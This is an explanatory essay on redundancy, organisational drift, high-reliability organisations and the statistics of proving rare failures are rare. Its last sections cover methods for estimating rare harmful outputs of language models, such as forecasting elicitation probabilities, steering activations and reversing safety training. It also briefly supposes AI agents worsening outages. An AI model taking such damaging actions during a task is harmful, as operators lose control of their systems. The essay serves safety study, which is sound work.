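Requiring two out of three signals to agree before a safeguard acts is a popular compromise, but it needs more equipment and a device to count the votes. Each added part can fail or interact with something else, as Amazon's duplicate Enactors did in the October 2025 outage.

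On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic safeguard acted on a false reading. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep. A sensor on each side of the nose measured this angle, but MCAS used only one of them at a time.

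On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, responded by pushing the nose down. The pilots raised it and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times, until the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, MCAS responded to the false reading as its designers intended.

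Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree. This comparison cannot identify which sensor is right, but that is unnecessary here because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

Backups can also make people too confident, as they did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Each joint between the segments of its booster rockets had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to seal in hot gas. Engineers worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber. Leveson and colleagues write that the decision to launch rested partly on the belief that the shuttle would survive even if the primary ring failed. But when the primary ring failed, it led the backup to fail too, and all seven astronauts died. If managers would have postponed the launch without a backup ring, having one did more harm than good, though nobody can be sure that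 they would have.

### The ironies of automation

Designers often rely on a person as the last backup. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes that person's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly, and take over when it fails. Skills fade without practice, so the more reliable the automation is, the less prepared the operator may be. Because the automation handles the easy situations, the operator takes over in unusual ones that need more skill than normal.

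On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft had three probes, but they were the same type and met the same ice. When their readings disagreed, the autopilot switched itself off, and the flight computers dropped the protection that normally keeps pilots from stalling the aircraft. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The ice had thus disabled the speed readings, the autopilot and the stall protection at nearly the same moment.

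The aircraft was still flyable, and the speed readings recovered in about a minute. But the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, stalled and began to fall. The pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped because the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose and the warning came back. The crew never regained control, and all 228 people aboard died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

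Aviation became much safer as automation spread, so these problems are not a reason to remove autopilots from airliners. Bainbridge's argument concerns the rare cases that remain. It implies that a company can treat a person as an independent backup only if that person regularly practises taking over and can see what the automation has been doing.

Software companies may soon face the same problem with AI agents. The entrepreneur Boris Tane has proposed that agents respond first to outages and call a person only when they cannot find a solution. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) predicts that some teams will do this and that it will often work. But he expects that agents will one day make a complicated outage worse while trying to fix it, before any person gets involved. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and what the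 agents had done, perhaps while the agents were still making changes.

Hochstein predicts this scenario but describes no outage in which it has happened. Simpler automation has already caused part of it, as the health checks did in Amazon's outage. An agent can take a much wider range of actions than a health check, so it could solve more problems but would also be harder to second-guess. Tane's plan depends on agents recognising when they can't handle a problem. If an agent misjudges that, it fails to call a human for the same reason that its repair fails.

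### Where redundancy works

Redundancy works very well when parts fail for separate reasons. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, this is generally true of hardware that wears out. In February 2021, a fan blade broke from metal fatigue in the right engine of United Airlines flight 328, a Boeing 777 that had just left Denver. The left engine kept running, and the pilots landed safely. Both engines were the same type and could develop the same kind of crack, but it was very unlikely that cracks would break blades in both during one flight.

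Maintenance can make separate backups fail together. In 1983, mechanics serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left the oil seals off each one. The engines leaked oil on the way from Miami to Nassau, and for a time none of them was running. The crew restarted one and landed. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft far from airports now generally avoid having one mechanic do the same work on both engines during the same visit, so that a repeated mistake is less likely to disable both.

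Software is a harder case because its faults come from design, not wear. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also found it problematic to assume that separately written programs fail independently. Taking a majority vote among programs can still help when their failures are not fully independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, individual programs failed about 700 times per million cases on average, while groups of three failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, groups of three would have failed about once per million cases.

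*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the acceptance tests. In 429 of a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case, compared with 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

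Voting in groups of three lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program was responsible for more than half of the individual failures, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. But 5,452 of the 17,296 possible groups still failed, on an average of about 416 cases each, and the worst group failed on 419. Such similar numbers suggest that voting removed the errors of single programs but had almost no effect on the main shared mistake.

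Programs written by different models fail somewhat more independently than programs written by the same model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to 12 models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share fell below 30%.

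Changing how models work on a problem can also reduce the errors they share. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into precise specifications. Using two different formal languages instead of one reduced the rate of shared errors from 10.1% to 5.7% on one set of tasks, but only from 25.2% to 21.9% on another.

Redundant programs are also useful for detecting trouble when a system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. Nobody needed to know which program was right, because trains can safely wait at a red light. But if both programs made the same mistake, the signal could wrongly stay green.

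## How daily operation departs from the design

Calculations about backups usually assume that every backup is in place and working. The plant at Three Mile Island did not match its design when the accident began. Someone had left two valves closed on the backup water supply, the relief valve had been leaking for weeks, and staff already knew about the faulty check valve that probably started the trouble. Researchers disagree about how far good management can prevent such differences.

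### Faults that are always present

The physician Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that complex systems always contain several flaws and normally "run as broken systems". Staff regard each flaw as minor because it cannot cause an accident alone. Removing them all would cost too much, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will contribute to an accident. The set of flaws keeps changing as people bring in new equipment, reorganise the work and repair old flaws.

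The system keeps working partly because it has backups and partly because its operators adapt. They reduce the strain on vulnerable parts, move resources to where they expect the most demand, and keep a way to retreat if something goes wrong. They also have to keep up production, so Cook calls all their actions gambles. People who know that a gamble ended in an accident think it was reckless, but hardly anyone examines similar gambles that succeeded.

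The treatise lists claims but gives little data to support them. Whether a catastrophe always needs several failures, as it claims, depends on how one counts them. Kuhn and colleagues counted a single condition behind the loss of Ariane 5, while the official inquiry described a series of mistaken decisions.

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, the psychologist James Reason (1990) distinguished active failures, which have an immediate bad effect, from latent failures, which lie dormant until something else triggers them. At Three Mile Island, cutting the emergency water was an active failure, and leaving the valves closed was a latent one. An industry analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants identified 387 root causes. Reason estimated that people were responsible for at least 92% of these, but that operators initiated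 only about 8%. Most of the others came from maintenance or from decisions by managers and organisations.

The 8% seems to cover only failures to follow procedures. Human performance problems were 52% of all causes, and 16% of those problems were failures to follow procedures. Adding lack of knowledge and miscommunication would raise the figure to about 21%. Reason could answer that managers are responsible for training, and even 21% is a small share.

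Reason compared latent failures to germs that live in the body and cause disease only when something else weakens it. He thought people could find these failures in advance, even though nobody can foresee every trigger. Cook is less hopeful, because a flaw may look harmless until it combines with others. Reason acknowledged that his comparison would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident.

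### Why safety margins shrink

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained why latent failures build up. He pictured the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first boundary, and workers find easier methods to stay away from the second. Both pressures move the work towards the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work and tend to keep the ones that save money or effort.

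Backups make this movement hard to notice. Suppose a plant has four independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and faces 20 dangerous situations a year. It will have an accident about once in 500 years. If the staff let two of the safeguards lapse completely, the rate rises to about once in five years. But the plant has a 55% chance of going three years without an accident, during which the shortcuts will seem to work.

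One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized near Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. Reason writes that the crew were overworked and understaffed, and that managers were pressing them to keep to the schedule. A high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship's bow low in the water. Rasmussen traced the accident to choices about ship design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables. Different people made these choices, each trying to be efficient, and none could easily see the combined effect on the ship.

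He concluded that such accidents need only a trigger, and that if one trigger is removed, another will probably set them off. This is plausible for Zeebrugge but hard to test in general, because an organisation near the boundary may have the same clean record as one far from it.

Breaking a rule does not always bring the work closer to danger. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can go on strike by following all their rules. People usually write instructions for one task at a time, but workers have to handle several at once. In Cook's account, the adaptations that keep a system running can also use up its safety margin. A manager who only checks whether staff follow the rules cannot tell which adaptations are using it up. Rasmussen expected people to use up any extra margin too. He recommended showing them where the safety boundary is and letting them learn to cope near it.

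In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how people can stop seeing a problem as a warning, which she called the normalisation of deviance. NASA's engineers repeatedly found damage to the shuttle's O-rings that the design did not allow for. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan found that they had largely followed NASA's rules, so following them more strictly would not have helped.

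The shuttle programme accepted many other known problems. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that it had over 3,000 waivers at any time, each allowing flights to go ahead with a potential problem unresolved. The programme had a little over 4,000 components in the most critical categories. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank during launches for two decades when a piece fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia in 2003. But NASA could not have waited to understand everything before flying, so a waiver was not in itself a sign of carelessness.

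### The Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear and nearly all the equipment worked. Investigators identified more than 130 mistakes but no single cause, according to *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* by Leveson, Allen and Storey.

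After the Gulf War, a coalition protected Kurdish refugees by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone in northern Iraq. Fighters patrolled the zone, and Black Hawk helicopters carried officials and supplies into it. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, directed them all. One controller on board handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. By 1994, the helicopters no longer operated under the normal arrangements.

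| Normal arrangement | Practice with the helicopters |
|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before anyone else enters | Helicopters had an official exception, but nobody told the fighter pilots |
| The zone controller takes over aircraft that enter | The other controller kept the helicopters |
| Aircraft switch to the zone's radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the earlier frequency |
| Aircraft change their identification code from 42 to 52 | Helicopter pilots did not know the zone had its own code |

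Each departure made some sense. The helicopters usually spent only a short time just inside the border, so handing them over twice probably seemed wasteful. The operation's commander testified that staff had described the earlier frequency to him as a safety measure, because Black Hawks lacked the fighters' jam-resistant radios. The fighter pilots could switch those radios to an ordinary mode, but their orders did not list Black Hawks among the aircraft that required this.

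The commander thought that the Army and the Air Force were coordinating properly. He also flew F-16 fighters, whose pilots received the helicopters' schedule every day, and he assumed that all the squadrons received it. The head of the F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get it because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their squadron leader had not asked for the schedule. A reorganisation had abolished the post that linked the two services, and nobody from the helicopter unit had attended the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months.

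That morning the Black Hawk pilots entered the zone, reported to the AWACS and landed at the town of Zakhu. Half an hour later they told the controller they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep in the zone. The controller did not know the code name or look it up, and he thought the helicopters would stay near the border. When their signals faded among the mountains, the AWACS crew removed the helicopter symbol from the radar screens.

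Soon after the F-15s entered the zone, the lead pilot detected a slow, low-flying aircraft that did not return the right identification code. A second identification system showed a friendly reply for one second and then none. The Air Force's investigating board blamed the missing reply on the helicopters' wrong code. But GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress, found that the F-15s should have received a reply in some of their checks whatever the code. Nobody has fully explained why they did not.

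The lead pilot reported the contact twice. The AWACS crew first told him they had nothing on radar there, then said they did, but never mentioned friendly helicopters. Each fighter flew past once for a closer look, at a speed and distance that made the pilots unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The lead pilot took the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. Extra fuel tanks on their sides made the Black Hawks look more like Hinds, and none of the pictures in his training had shown these tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement, and each pilot fired one missile.

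### Practical drift

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had himself been a victim of friendly fire, explains the accident in *Friendly Fire* as the result of practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes Snook's four stages of drift. First, designers write rules for the worst case, in which every group depends closely on the others. In ordinary operation, many of those rules turn out to be unnecessary. Each group then adapts its work to local needs, which works well while the groups seldom depend on one another. Finally, an unusual situation makes them depend on one another again, and each group assumes that the others are following the written rules, although it often does not follow them itself.

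The AWACS crews' handling of helicopters fits this pattern. It seemed safe as long as the helicopters stayed near the border, and it failed on a day when they flew deep into the zone. The operation's leaders knew that daily practice could drift from what crews had learned in the United States, so they put experienced staff on each new AWACS crew's first flight to explain how things were really done. On the day of the failure, one of these experts was on a break in the galley, and another had gone to read and nap.

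Some of what went wrong had causes other than drift. Leveson and colleagues found that nobody had ever written procedures for handling helicopters in the zone, so the controllers adapted the ones for aeroplanes as best they could. The radios were incompatible because the Army and the Air Force had updated their equipment at different times. Snook suggested that a broken computer terminal disrupted the handover by keeping the two controllers from their usual seats. The researchers reject this because controllers normally kept control of helicopters instead of handing them over, even when they sat side by side.

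The fighter pilots' haste is even harder to describe as drift. Their orders required them to report an unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who had the authority to stop an attack. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's instruction to break off an intercept, and the director of operations then repeated the rule. Officials told GAO that discipline among F-15 pilots was poor and that their rivalry with F-16 pilots had intensified. The officials saw no need for the pilots to hurry, since the helicopters posed no threat. According to the publisher's summary of Snook's book, everyone behaved as theory would predict. That may include the pilots, but rivalry and poor discipline are different causes from practical drift and need different remedies.

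Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios after the shootdown. Commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily orders within a day of it.

### High-reliability organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took a more optimistic view of what organisations can do about such problems. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin began to study organisations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. The first three, according to Roberts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, were the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and Diablo Canyon, a nuclear power plant in California. The project began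 with a one-day workshop on a carrier, where managers from all three organisations felt they faced the same challenges. The researchers then made detailed case studies, but formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first because the researchers did not know enough to ask the right questions.

They found that authority in these organisations changed with the workload. Reason writes that rank decided who gave orders in routine work, but at busy times people deferred to whoever had the relevant skill. In an emergency, everyone switched to a rehearsed plan. When an air traffic controller had unusually many aircraft on screen, colleagues gathered round, watched for danger and silently pointed to it, then left when the load eased.

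In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld distilled the research into five habits, which Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study near misses and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** The organisation employs people with varied backgrounds, who can offer different explanations of the same event.
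- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether the known inputs explain it.
- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise improvising, so that they can deal with surprises.
- **Loosely specified structures.** People make decisions in their own area of expertise, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

These habits would work against drift. Staff preoccupied with failure, for example, would have treated the helicopter pilots' complaint about radar locks as a near miss and investigated it.

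### Were these organisations a fair test?

Roberts acknowledges that most of this research starts with organisations that the researchers already consider reliable. Unless they also look for the same habits in organisations with bad records, they cannot tell whether the habits prevent accidents. The group also studied only parts of larger organisations, such as flight operations on an aircraft carrier. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a high-reliability organisation. One early definition was an organisation that could have had a catastrophe tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation still operating would meet that definition.

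Dulac and colleagues object mainly that the organisations, including air traffic control and aircraft carriers, were loosely coupled by design. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". People cannot have such knowledge of the systems Perrow calls complex, so Dulac and colleagues think the organisations' good safety records support his theory. Safety was also easy to put first on a peacetime carrier, which can cancel flights without serious consequences, whereas Shuttle managers were under pressure to launch.

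Diablo Canyon fits this objection less well, since Perrow's chart put nuclear plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems. Dulac and colleagues omit the plant from their list of the organisations studied and name power grid management instead. But one plant's good record is weak evidence, because even a fairly dangerous plant will usually go many years without a disaster.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes repeated near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, which had seemed to favour the optimists because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran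 to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, to stop them.

A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. An optimist could point out that people caught both mistakes, and that the officer on the runway improvised as Weick and colleagues would recommend. But Sagan found that the military often failed to learn from such events, partly because the people involved had reasons to play them down. This is harder for the optimists to explain, because learning from near misses is central to their theory.

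### Evidence that could separate the views

The two theories make different predictions about organisations with similar hazards. If habits matter most, accident rates at plants with the same design should vary widely with how their staff work. If Perrow is right, even the best-run plants with a complex, tightly coupled design should have more system accidents than ordinary plants with a simpler one. To test this, researchers would need to rate both habits and designs before looking at the accident records. They would also need to compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, as Dulac and colleagues recommend.

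Serious accidents are too rare for a small study, so researchers would also have to count near misses. Careful organisations probably report more near misses, which would make them look more dangerous, so outside observers would have to do the counting.

Reason cites one roughly similar comparison, by Urban Kjellén in 1983, of safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise alike. The companies differed most in how much their top managers cared about safety, and next most in how well they gathered and used safety information. This supports the optimists, but the work was on occupational accidents, which may have little in common with rare catastrophes.

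Bisbey noted in 2014 that everything known about practical drift came from looking back after accidents. Researchers who start with accidents cannot learn how often organisations drift just as far without an accident. To find out, they would have to compare practice with procedure repeatedly in many organisations and then see which of them had accidents.

### People and AI in one organisation

In 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposed that when AI is used for dangerous work, the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation. He wanted AI systems to look for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour and the human team's, and to be able to halt operations if the team became overconfident or inattentive.

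Dietterich also advised against using AI where the people around it could not achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it helped them catch 234 wanted people but also raised 2,451 false alarms. Staff at an event could check every alarm, but an officer alerted by a body camera could not do so while facing someone who may be armed.

The objection to the Berkeley studies applies to this proposal too. The organisations in those studies understood their technology almost completely, but nobody understands a trained model that well. The power to halt operations helps only when stopping is safe. Dietterich recommended combining diverse models so that an error in one would matter less, but later experiments found that different models share many of their errors.

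*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes how AI tools can widen the gap between the official way of working and the real one. Allspaw takes the pattern from David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how new technology changes people's work. A new tool raises expectations of what staff can produce, but also complicates their work in ways its designers did not foresee. Staff develop workarounds to cope. These hide the complications from managers, who see the work going smoothly and blame human error when a workaround fails.

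Developers who use AI to write code have to review work whose reasoning they cannot see, which is harder than reviewing their own. They make private rules, such as never letting the AI agent change the login code or always checking that the software packages it imports exist. Managers come to expect the higher output that AI makes possible, and developers begin to skim the code. When a flaw gets through, people conclude that the developer should have caught it.

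Something similar can happen when engineers ask an AI agent to diagnose an outage. Experienced engineers know the system well enough to notice when the agent gives a wrong diagnosis confidently. Newer colleagues who have always had the agent may never learn it that well, and may rely on the agent's answers instead of examining the system themselves.

Allspaw invented these cases to illustrate the pattern, so they aren't evidence of how common it is. A company could start to find out by asking its developers which private rules they use. Until it does, it may unknowingly lose a safeguard whenever an experienced developer leaves.

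## What testing and proof can show about rare failures

An organisation close to an accident can go years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Engineers testing a new system have the same problem, but they can quantify it. A test without failures puts an upper limit on how often the system is likely to fail, and a longer test gives a lower limit. For the most dangerous systems, no practical test is long enough to show that failures are sufficiently rare.

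### How long a test has to last

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). If λ is 3/t, this chance is e⁻³, or about 5%. After t hours without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/t, because a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of that length.

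If a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the test only rules out failure rates above about one per 333 hours. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, a single machine would have to run without failing for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

Engineers do set requirements this strict. For civil airliners, the limit for catastrophic failures was one per billion hours (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a system that only just met this limit would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so they did not find the requirement unreasonable. But it excluded software faults, because the aviation authorities had no confidence in any method of estimating them. The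 authorities issued guidelines on good practice and documentation instead.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought projects could rarely afford more than ten copies.

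Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the test much. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones get harder to find. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

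### What a clean test adds to earlier evidence

The 3/t rule limits the failure rate, but people usually want to know how likely a system is to keep working. The answer depends partly on what they believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no prior evidence and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. If the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for a further t hours is

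t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours the observer should expect only an even chance of another 1,000. The chance of another 9,000 failure-free hours is 10%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore worked out what an engineer would need to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the engineer had to believe before the test that the chance was 45.8%, so the test added only about four percentage points.

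### Ways around the limit

These calculations assume that the failure rate is constant, that the test resembles real use and that testers notice every failure. If the rate is constant, many copies running at once can replace one copy running for a long time. The table shows how long a test without failures must last to give 95% confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | One machine | 1,000 machines |
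|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 per million hours | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 per billion hours | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A million copies could complete the largest of these tests in 125 days, which is feasible for some software. But suppose the program contains a counter that overflows after 200 days of continuous running. All million copies would pass the test, yet every copy in use would fail once it had run for 200 days.

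Systems that act only occasionally are easier to test. An emergency shutdown system may wait for years, but testers can simulate one emergency after another. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually need more time to process each input, and that testing also requires checking each answer. Aircraft controls gain nothing from this method because they process about ten inputs a second.

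Designers can also avoid relying so heavily on one piece of software. British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 simulated demands without a failure would support a rate of one failure in 10,000 with 95% confidence. If a plant needs an emergency shutdown once a year, software with that failure rate would fail to provide it once in 10,000 years on average. The plant can then be safer than testers could show any single part to be, provided the emergency does not also disable the shutdown system.

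A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of not being as reliable as required. A product counts as a success only if it met that requirement, which may take decades of use to establish.

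Simple designs and small changes to trusted ones give people better reasons for confidence before testing starts. They also make it easier to calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts. But such calculations can hide an assumption that no test could confirm, such as that the parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the system was about 1,000 times safer than it was.

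### Rare behaviour in language models

The same arithmetic applies to AI models, with conversations in place of hours. Suppose a model does something harmful once in ten million conversations. A test of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of showing the behaviour. If people have a billion conversations with the model, the harm will happen about 100 times. Developers would need 30 million test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

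Developers sometimes report that a behaviour never occurred in a test. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". In one of their examples, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded work in 2,800 evaluation runs. By the 3/t rule, it could still misgrade work as often as about once in 930 runs.

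*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates rare behaviour from smaller tests, using the fact that a model's answers vary at random. A prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. The paper calls this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. It distinguishes riskier prompts from safer ones even if the model refuses every time during the test.

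The method converts each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to these ten scores and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use.

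Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line of this kind it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

Jones and colleagues tried this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence,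 because that is much less work than checking every possible harmful answer.

The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions, but they could not check this. They also drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source, which makes forecasting easier than it would be in practice.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. One likely reason for such errors is that a rare kind of prompt appears in use but not in the test. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts then describes only those prompts, and a better fit would not help if the rare kind has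 little to do with them.

One remedy is to train the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. Developers repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the worst-case risk. But the original set must already include the dangerous kinds of input, because a kind missing from both the test and deployment sets produces no forecast error for training to reduce.

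### Making rare answers common

Testing one answer per prompt can miss rare failures, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time it is sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

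Sampling so many answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. A harmful answer that was 1,000 times as likely in the altered model as in the original counted as a thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, even harmless rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

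Reichherzer and colleagues developed a related method for models trained to avoid a particular failure. They compare the model before and after this training, then reverse the change and keep going in that direction until the failure is common. From the failures they see, they estimate how quickly the rate falls as the model is changed back to the safer version. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

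These methods need access to the model's internal workings or its exact probabilities, which outsiders often lack. Users also have to define the failure in advance. The methods therefore let them measure a known danger with much less effort, but are little help in finding one that nobody has thought to look for.

### When use differs from the test

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program has no single reliability, because how often it fails depends on how people use it. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Combinatorial tests find many faults efficiently, but they do not show how often users will meet the remaining ones. This is especially hard for AI developers to estimate, because people try new tasks when a more capable model appears, and attackers change their methods when old ones stop working.

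One answer is to test with real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has a new model write another. AI graders then count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their predictions before looking at what happened after release.

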